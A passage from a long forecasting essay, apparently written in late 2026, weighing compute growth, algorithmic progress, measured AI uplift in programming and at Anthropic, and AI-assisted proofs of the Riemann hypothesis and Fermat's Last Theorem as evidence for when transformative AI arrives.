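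They extrapolated this to the scale of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer and Chinchilla's way of dividing compute made up 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both produce larger gains in larger runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho's group, estimates that Chinchilla's method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for Google's much larger PaLM.

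If most efficiency gains work this way, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. But the extrapolation is long, from LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷ operations to training runs of about 10²³. It also leaves out most of the gains from better data, which Patel and Han found to be larger than the gains from better models.

### Cotra's biological anchors

If a forecaster knew how much effective compute transformative AI required, they could estimate its arrival date from the growth rate. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors used the brain to estimate that requirement. It assumed that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over the roughly one billion seconds a person takes to grow up. Its upper estimate was about 10⁴¹ operations, the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra put most of her weight on estimates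 in between, based on how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's capacity would need. She then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending to estimate when somebody could afford such a run, and got a median of 2050.

Developers have passed Cotra's lowest anchor, the computation in a human upbringing, without producing transformative AI. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, 500 times that anchor. Cotra had given the anchor little weight. She was less accurate about algorithms, because she expected the compute requirement to halve only every two to three years. Halving every eight months would reduce the requirement about 33,000-fold over a decade, compared with 16-fold if it halved every two and a half years. In 2022 she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040.

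Forecasters still project effective compute, but few now use the brain to estimate how much transformative AI will require. The estimates from biological anchors differed by 17 orders of magnitude, and better projections of chip prices can't narrow that range.

### From building site to released model

A decision to build more computing capacity takes years to show up in a public model. A site with a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cloud company CoreWeave used to take about three months to install the chips, but had cut this to weeks by late 2025. The largest pretraining runs then take three or four months. After pretraining, developers do reinforcement learning and safety tests, and often release the model gradually. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it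 until April 2025.

The newest public model therefore usually reflects hardware that was running six months to a year earlier. In that time, the largest site can double or triple in capacity. This table lists some of the sites that have held the record for capacity, measured by how many Nvidia H100 chips would match their computing power. The figures come from a June 2026 dataset by Epoch AI, except Colossus 2's, which comes from Epoch's November update.

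| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 |
| October 2027, planned | Goodnight (Google) | 2,000,000 |
| January 2028, planned | Hyperion (Meta) | 3,700,000 |

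An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 100,000 H100s running for three months do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a little less than it took to train Grok 4. Colossus 2 could do nearly 5 × 10²⁷ in the same time, though its owner may not devote the whole site to one run.

The computing capacity of the largest site had been doubling every seven months. At that pace it would reach about six million H100-equivalents in January 2028, well above the 3.7 million planned. Because the biggest sites take so long to build, another site large enough to close the gap would probably have to be under construction already. The schedule can change, though. In June, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July and no site to exceed that until October 2027, but by November it had reached 1.5 million. Developers can also train one model across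 several sites.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's total roughly tripled in 2025. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs have grown fivefold a year since 2020, but outsiders have little data on the leading companies' runs after early 2025.

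### What a disappointing model shows

A company that released a disappointing model in February 2026 would probably have trained it on 2025 hardware. Even at the end of 2025, the largest site had less than a third of Colossus 2's current capacity. The result would be evidence about training runs at 2025 scale, and only indirectly about larger ones.

The run may not even have been much larger than its predecessor. OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years after GPT-4, possibly because the company kept failing to scale up. In February 2026, Anson Ho remarked that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. OpenAI may hardly have tried scaling during the loss plateau that some people cited as proof that scaling had stopped working.

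A run that used ten times the compute and ended with a loss well above the predicted curve would be a much better reason to expect slower progress than one weak release. The company that did the run would know its compute and loss. Outsiders usually know neither, so they should be slow to change their forecasts after such a release.

If pretraining stalled, anyone who expected AGI soon mainly because pretraining kept improving would lose their main reason for expecting it, but the stall wouldn't necessarily delay AGI. Pretraining only has to produce a model good enough for reinforcement learning to turn into an automated AI researcher, which could then find other ways to make progress. If existing models are already good enough, a stall would have little effect on when AGI arrives.

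How much a forecaster should update therefore depends on how likely they thought it was that the existing scale would be enough. Suppose two forecasters both give a 70% chance of automated AI research by 2030. The first assigns 30% to routes that need only today's pretraining plus more reinforcement learning, and 40% to routes that need much larger pretraining runs. The second assigns 60% and 10%. If both become certain that larger runs won't help before 2030, the first should drop to 30% and the second only to 60%.

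In practice, a stall in pretraining would slow even the routes that don't strictly require larger runs, because reinforcement learning works better on stronger pretrained models. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 made a stall less likely. Forecasters who moved their dates later because they thought pretraining had ended should move them earlier by about the same amount.

### Did reinforcement learning give a one-time boost?

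The opposite mistake is to treat a temporary acceleration as permanent. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argued that this was happening with METR's measurements. Time horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. The post attributed much of the speedup to reinforcement learning, which developers had been scaling up from a very small base.

Suppose a company uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and two years later uses the same amount for both. If its pretraining compute grew fourfold a year over those two years, its reinforcement learning compute grew 1,600-fold, or 40-fold a year. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. Any progress that came from the 40-fold growth should then slow down.

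The post predicted that the slowdown would begin in 2026 and that horizons would again double every seven months in 2027. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than if they had doubled every seven months throughout, a gain equal to about two extra years of ordinary progress. A commentator who had made a similar argument in August 2025 thought that reinforcement learning had almost caught up already, and that the whole effect would bring the older trend forward by less than a year.

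By November 2026 there was little sign of the slowdown. METR's estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months, about the same as the post's figure for 2024 and 2025. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, a rise Epoch AI describes as linear. Non-reasoning models had gained six points a year.

The raw horizons leave more room for doubt. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. Continued doubling every 3.6 months would have raised that to about 54 hours a year later, and an immediate switch to doubling every seven months would have raised it to about 17. The gradual slowdown over 2026 that the post predicted would have given about 30 hours, close to the 27 METR reported. But METR measured the two horizons on different tasks, and the Opus 4.5 figure was very uncertain.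 The comparison is therefore too weak to outweigh two fitted trends, although a line fitted over several years could hide a recent slowdown.

The prediction that the boost from reinforcement learning would end by early 2026 looks wrong, or at least the expected slowdown didn't appear. The post's own prediction has until the end of 2027 to come true. The mechanism could be right even if horizons never slow down, because another source of progress may have replaced reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining began improving quickly in 2026, at about the time the argument implied that gains from reinforcement learning should fade. If progress consists of a series of temporary boosts, extrapolating the fast trend assumes that developers will keep finding new ones. They have done so once, which is weak evidence that they will continue.

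### How long would a thousandfold increase take?

Imagine that some milestone needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. If algorithms improve threefold a year and physical compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows 12-fold, and the wait is:

log(1,000) ÷ log(3 × 4) ≈ 2.8 years

If physical compute grows only twofold, effective compute grows sixfold and the wait is 3.9 years. The rate of algorithmic progress matters at least as much:

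| Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute grows twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3.7 years | 5.9 years |
| 3-fold | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |

These figures assume that algorithms would improve at the same rate with less compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite. In their model, a time horizon depends on effective compute. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a while, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of everything else:

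growth rate of the horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

Going from fourfold to twofold a year halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic progress would likewise fall from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year, and the thousandfold increase would take 5.6 years instead of 3.9.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose versions share algorithms but differ in compute. Horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, flattening somewhat at the top. The researchers don't consider this decisive. They then projected when a one-month horizon would arrive under OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The projected date was 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% success, and seven years later than the simple trend implied at 80% success.

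Those dates started from the old seven-month doubling time. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, horizons would reach one month in autumn 2027, before the planned slowdown. A slowdown delays only the milestones that developers haven't reached when it starts, which is why Whitfill and colleagues found the longest delays for the most demanding ones. Faster progress makes compute limits less important to when an Automated Coder arrives, but they could still greatly delay later milestones.

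The 2024 acceleration is also a problem for the model. As *METR Time Horizons* points out, horizons began growing much faster although compute didn't, so the constant in the equation can change. The model also leaves out human and AI research labour. If AI researchers could improve algorithms quickly without many more chips, a compute slowdown would have a smaller effect than the model predicts.

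### Why the next few years get so much of the probability

Most forecasters don't know whether a milestone needs ten times today's effective compute or a trillion times. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the next 12 tenfold increases. If effective compute grows 12-fold in a year, that covers 1.08 of those increases, so the chance of reaching the milestone that year is about 9%. With sixfold growth, the chance is 6.5%. If compute and algorithms each improve by only 50% a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold and the yearly chance is under 3%.

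A forecaster who expects the building of new compute to slow can think AGI quite likely by the early 2030s and still give a large share of the probability to much later dates. One who reasons from the schedule for building compute gives about 10% a year from 2027 to 2032, and notably less after that. The probability doesn't fall as soon as building slows, because researchers can take years to discover what a new amount of compute makes possible.

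The leading AI companies can't keep increasing their compute at the present rate for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold, they would have about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. For that supply to grow fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even allowing for better chips.

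That spending is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can borrow for some time, but a few more doublings of spending would require AI to speed up economic growth substantially. In November, Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a lack of funding wasn't yet holding back growth.

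Power mainly limits how quickly companies can build. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the developers of the largest proposed campuses, which would draw several gigawatts each, intend to generate their own electricity off the grid. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-speed memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, not the processors themselves. Serving customers also takes up chips that could be used for training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for model output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing three- to fourfold.

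In 2025 Epoch AI judged that companies could probably overcome the obstacles to scaling through 2030. By May 2026 it was warning that fourfold growth couldn't last without an economic transformation. It still doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly. Chip performance per dollar has been rising by about 49% a year, and even a constant budget adds to the stock of chips for several years. Progress after 2030 would then depend more on algorithms, so a forecaster who expects AI to improve algorithms much faster than people can has less reason to lower the probability of transformative AI arriving in the 2030s.

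## Measured speed-ups in programming and AI research

A forecast that extends a past trend assumes research will continue at its past pace. If AI speeds up AI research, the forecast date will be too late. Suppose a milestone requires as much progress as researchers used to make in four years. If they now work twice as fast, the milestone is two years away. If their pace doubles again after the first year, it is a year and a half away.

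Forecasters call the factor by which AI speeds up work "uplift". Researchers have measured it for single programming tasks, for a whole software company and, in 2026, for one of the leading AI developers. The results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, partly because the studies measured different things.

### From faster coding to faster progress

A researcher might spend four hours a day writing code and four hours reading results, talking to colleagues and deciding what to try next. If an AI tool made the coding ten times as fast but didn't help with the rest, the coding would take 24 minutes and the whole day's work 4 hours 24 minutes, so the researcher would be about 1.8 times as productive. Even instant coding could only double the researcher's output, unless they changed how they divided their time.

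The company's overall progress speeds up by less than that, because researchers also need chips to run experiments, and faster researchers don't come with more chips. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt:

overall speed-up = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, researchers who are 1.8 times as productive make the company's progress about 1.4 times as fast. A tenfold gain in coding speed therefore speeds up overall progress, which is what matters for a timeline, by only about 40%. The exponents are rough guesses, but anyone who estimates uplift has to specify whether they mean the speed of coding, of researchers' work or of overall progress.

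### Randomized trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment METR ran in early 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up individual programming tasks. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

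Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

Screen recordings suggested that people using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on work they knew better, which suggests that AI would have helped more on unfamiliar or smaller projects.

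The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the best models of early 2025 had time horizons of about an hour. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant. They believed tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, but the tasks took 119% as long, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time taken by both groups, though neither result rules out zero effect. The cut was 18% for the returning programmers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

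By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but he or she would need 20 hours to do alone. Another finished none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. People also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task had taken.

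An experiment can miss much of AI's benefit if programmers withhold the tasks best suited to it. Suppose they withhold a fifth of their work, on which AI would save 80% of the time, and AI saves 4% on the rest. The experiment would find a saving of 4%, but the true saving would be 19%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some evidence that programmers can tell which tasks AI will help with. AI saved about 6% of the time across all tasks and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected a substantial saving.

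METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed up experienced programmers, but the experiment can't show by how much. The problem gets worse as models improve, because the people who benefit most from AI are also the least willing to work without it for an experiment. METR therefore thinks its February estimates are probably lower bounds.

### More code, fewer releases

Studies that use company records don't need to recruit people willing to work without AI, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. They reached the target ten months later. Pull requests per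 active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it with the output of colleagues whose use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% at first and reached about 1.5 times its old level as developers used AI more. The rest of the increase came at about the same time for everyone, in early 2026. Either better models or something else may have caused it, so AI's total effect could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 2.09-fold.

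Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so even the lower figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at under 20%, though they probably attribute some of AI's growing benefit to general changes over time. Output roughly tripled among the quarter of developers who used AI most, but productive people may just use it more.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise either. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. In their study, He and colleagues could not measure what the extra code was worth. They also found a gain of 44% in newer parts of the codebase but only 12%, too small to distinguish from zero, in parts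 dating from before 2022. This fits METR's early result, since the participants in that study worked on large projects that were ten years old on average.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined whether the extra code reached users, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Tools that complete a line of code raised activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise.

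Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard economic model, if the two contribute equally at first and human effort stays fixed, 2.8 times as much AI work raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

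AI companies avoid some of the limits that ordinary software firms face. Total app usage may stay flat because people have limited time for apps, but a training method can improve the next model without attracting any customers. AI research is still limited by chips and by judgement about which experiments are worth running. Data from inside AI companies are therefore much better evidence for a timeline than data from ordinary software firms.

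### What Anthropic's code output implies

In a 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. It added that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa tried to work out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be to produce that much code. If coding took up a fraction β of their time before AI, and code output rose by a factor *M*, a simple model gives:

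speed-up of researchers = *M*^β

If β is one half, researchers who produce eight times as much code are 2.8 times as productive. This is a larger gain than the earlier example with a fixed working day allowed, because researchers can use the time they save to write more useful code. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between code and the rest of research. When Kwa varied the elasticity from 0.5 to 2, the result stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. A lower elasticity would require implausibly fast coding. At 0.3, each hour of coding would have to produce about 114 times as much as before to explain the eightfold rise.

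The estimate is more sensitive to how much the code is worth. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Correcting for that would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. With that lower figure, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with the most important code gives a speed-up of about two. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that draws the dependencies between tasks in a project. His best guess is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though he notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree.

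By autumn the reported figures were much larger. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Putting 45 into Kwa's formula gives a researcher speed-up of 6.7, but the estimate is no longer robust, running from 3.7 to 12 over the same range of elasticities. If the 45-fold figure is comparable with the earlier one, code output rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and it is hard to believe that the amount of useful code rose that much.

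In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is more useful to a forecaster than a count of lines of code, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also gives little information about which work Claude led, since a model could lead a quarter of all projects without leading any of those that matter most to the next model.

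### Testing a claimed fourfold gain

The median respondent in an Anthropic staff survey in March 2026 reported producing four times as much with AI. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, if researchers really were four times as productive, overall progress should have been about 2.1 times as fast. But in April Anthropic stated that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling.

One explanation is that staff overestimated their gains. If they overestimated by a factor of 1.5, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, the real gain was 2.7-fold and overall progress was about 1.7 times as fast. That is still not obviously "well short of" double. Either the staff overestimated by more than the programmers did, or scarce chips hold back progress more than the rule of thumb allows. Respondents may also have counted work that was new but not very valuable.

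Greenblatt seems to have expected much less. He had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By Greenblatt's formula, that would require researchers to be only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's use of an earlier staff survey. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the survey. People also find it very hard to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, and employees of an AI company may be more enthusiastic about its product than most people.

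### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Later in the year, Anthropic gave METR access to data that let it measure the company's progress directly. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees and saw internal data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, but did not use those models.

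The main published evidence is Anthropic's capability index, AECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, including how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

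The index alone is therefore compatible with almost no acceleration. But after considering the other evidence too, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR had no decisive evidence for this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried many more.

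In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12-fold in October. METR gave this estimate little weight because people had answered with emoji reactions and without much thought. It also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own, which is a useful check on Anthropic's figure of 26%.

Outsiders can't verify most of the case for METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI and its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and indicate where a redaction mattered. Its conclusion is therefore a judgement by people who saw the data, which is stronger evidence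 than a company's own claim but much weaker than data that other researchers could analyse.

METR's independence matters more than usual for that reason. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data.

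Anthropic had incentives to report either a high or a low speed-up. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may pay more for a company whose product improves itself. But its safety policy sets a threshold at an AI-driven doubling of progress, and a company may not want to announce that it has crossed its own threshold. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than double. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

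### Did Anthropic catch up or speed up?

A company's progress can speed up without AI's help, for instance through a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspected happened at Anthropic. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but better use of the same compute could still explain it. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. It warns that Anthropic's progress had been fairly slow before then, which makes the later pace look more impressive, and that the company may have tuned its models to the tests.

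Industry-wide figures give some support to the idea that Anthropic was catching up. The best score on Epoch AI's index did not start rising twice as fast in late 2025, and the growth of METR's time horizons has sped up only a little. If AI had doubled the pace of research at every leading company for a full year, both trends should have sped up more.

Both trends rely on released models, which weakens these comparisons. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, followed by progress at the old rate. The later unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. Industry figures may show the same change once such models come out.

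The evidence still favours a real acceleration at Anthropic, with AI as a major cause. METR's staff had not expected to find one, and they saw more relevant data than anyone else outside the company. But the size of AI's contribution is so uncertain that forecasters should probably allow for anything from a 20% speed-up to a doubling or more.

### How a twofold speed-up changes a date

Researchers would have to become much more than twice as productive for overall progress to double. They would have to be 3.5 times as productive by Greenblatt's formula, and about ten times as productive by Cotra's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

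She reasons that if AI speeds up progress in algorithms but not the growth in chips, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speed-up is even higher after several months.

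Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up in Anthropic's polls. This agreement only weakly supports her figure, because METR put little trust in the polls and small changes to her assumptions would produce a very different number. The two calculations start from the same doubling but give 3.5 and ten, which shows how hard it is to convert one kind of uplift into another.

Her last step matters most for timelines. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed amount of AI help speeds up progress only temporarily. Researchers who stayed ten times as productive would progress rapidly at first, then slow towards the old pace as the easier improvements ran out. AI has to keep making researchers faster to sustain the doubled pace, and its help has to grow faster still for the pace to double again. Better models might provide this growing help, because each one can help to build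 the next. Several forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's assessment.

Forecasters who accept METR's conclusion should shorten the remaining wait if they are extending a trend from 2024 and early 2025. If they use only Anthropic's results since October 2025, their trend already includes the acceleration, and halving the wait would count it twice. The shorter wait also applies only to abilities like those AECI measures. METR cautions that AECI may not reflect progress on broader, less well-defined work, and an AI company could double its pace on tasks with clear answers while improving much more slowly at deciding what to research.

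## Landmark results in mathematics and software

METR found that by October 2026 AI systems at Anthropic had not carried out a major model-training task on their own. A few weeks later, an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Such results get far more attention than productivity studies, but each is a single case.

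A landmark result proves that AI can do a particular thing, and it refutes claims that some barrier made it impossible. It doesn't give a success rate, because the failed attempts may never come to light. Similarly, a medical case report of one patient's recovery from a disease thought incurable shows that recovery is possible, but not how many other patients took the same drug and died. A landmark result also can't show how fast AI is improving, which takes at least two comparable measurements, or how well AI does at other kinds of work. A model that completes one year-long project may still fail half of all 27-hour tasks.

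### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the important zeros of a function related to the distribution of prime numbers lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but it raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Scientific American judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than before.

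Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work in a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He had planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right analogous setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, Claude suggested how long to make a chain of constructions that the argument depends on. Alpöge's timeline covers less than six weeks, from a result that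 OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November.

This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude. Outsiders often can't establish who contributed what. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Mathematicians had already been exchanging rumours about where the proof came from. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

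The Riemann proof can be checked without relying on Alpöge's account. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was written with the help of three AI systems and still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that this one gives none. A lack of insight hardly changes what the case shows about AI's ability, but it does affect how quickly other mathematicians can build on the result.

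### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, so AI's task was to translate a known proof into Lean. A proof written for human readers skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of published work, while a Lean proof must include every step. Mathematicians expected the translation to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort since 2024, and *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* reports that he spent most of 2025 on a project about a single result known since the 1960s.

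Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including about 29,500 theorems that the final proof uses. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally set priorities or offered encouragement.

However, people had contributed a good deal before the run began. The agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other project. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of what other agents had done. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which, so an agent can see what to prove next.

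The agents produced about six billion tokens, which The Next Web calculates would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable Claude model. Buzzard's grant is £1 million over five years, but it also pays for work that Anthropic didn't do, such as adding basic number theory to Mathlib, Lean's main shared library. Mathlib wouldn't accept Anthropic's code in its current form. The library already has about 3,000 proposed changes waiting, so reviewing now limits progress more than writing proofs does.

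In November, a second team reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, nine times as fast as the first team three months earlier, using a third as many tokens and no guidance from a researcher. The speedup doesn't measure progress, because the second team had 1,000 agents, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). Still, the repeat makes it unlikely that the first success was a fluke.

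### Half a million lines of code

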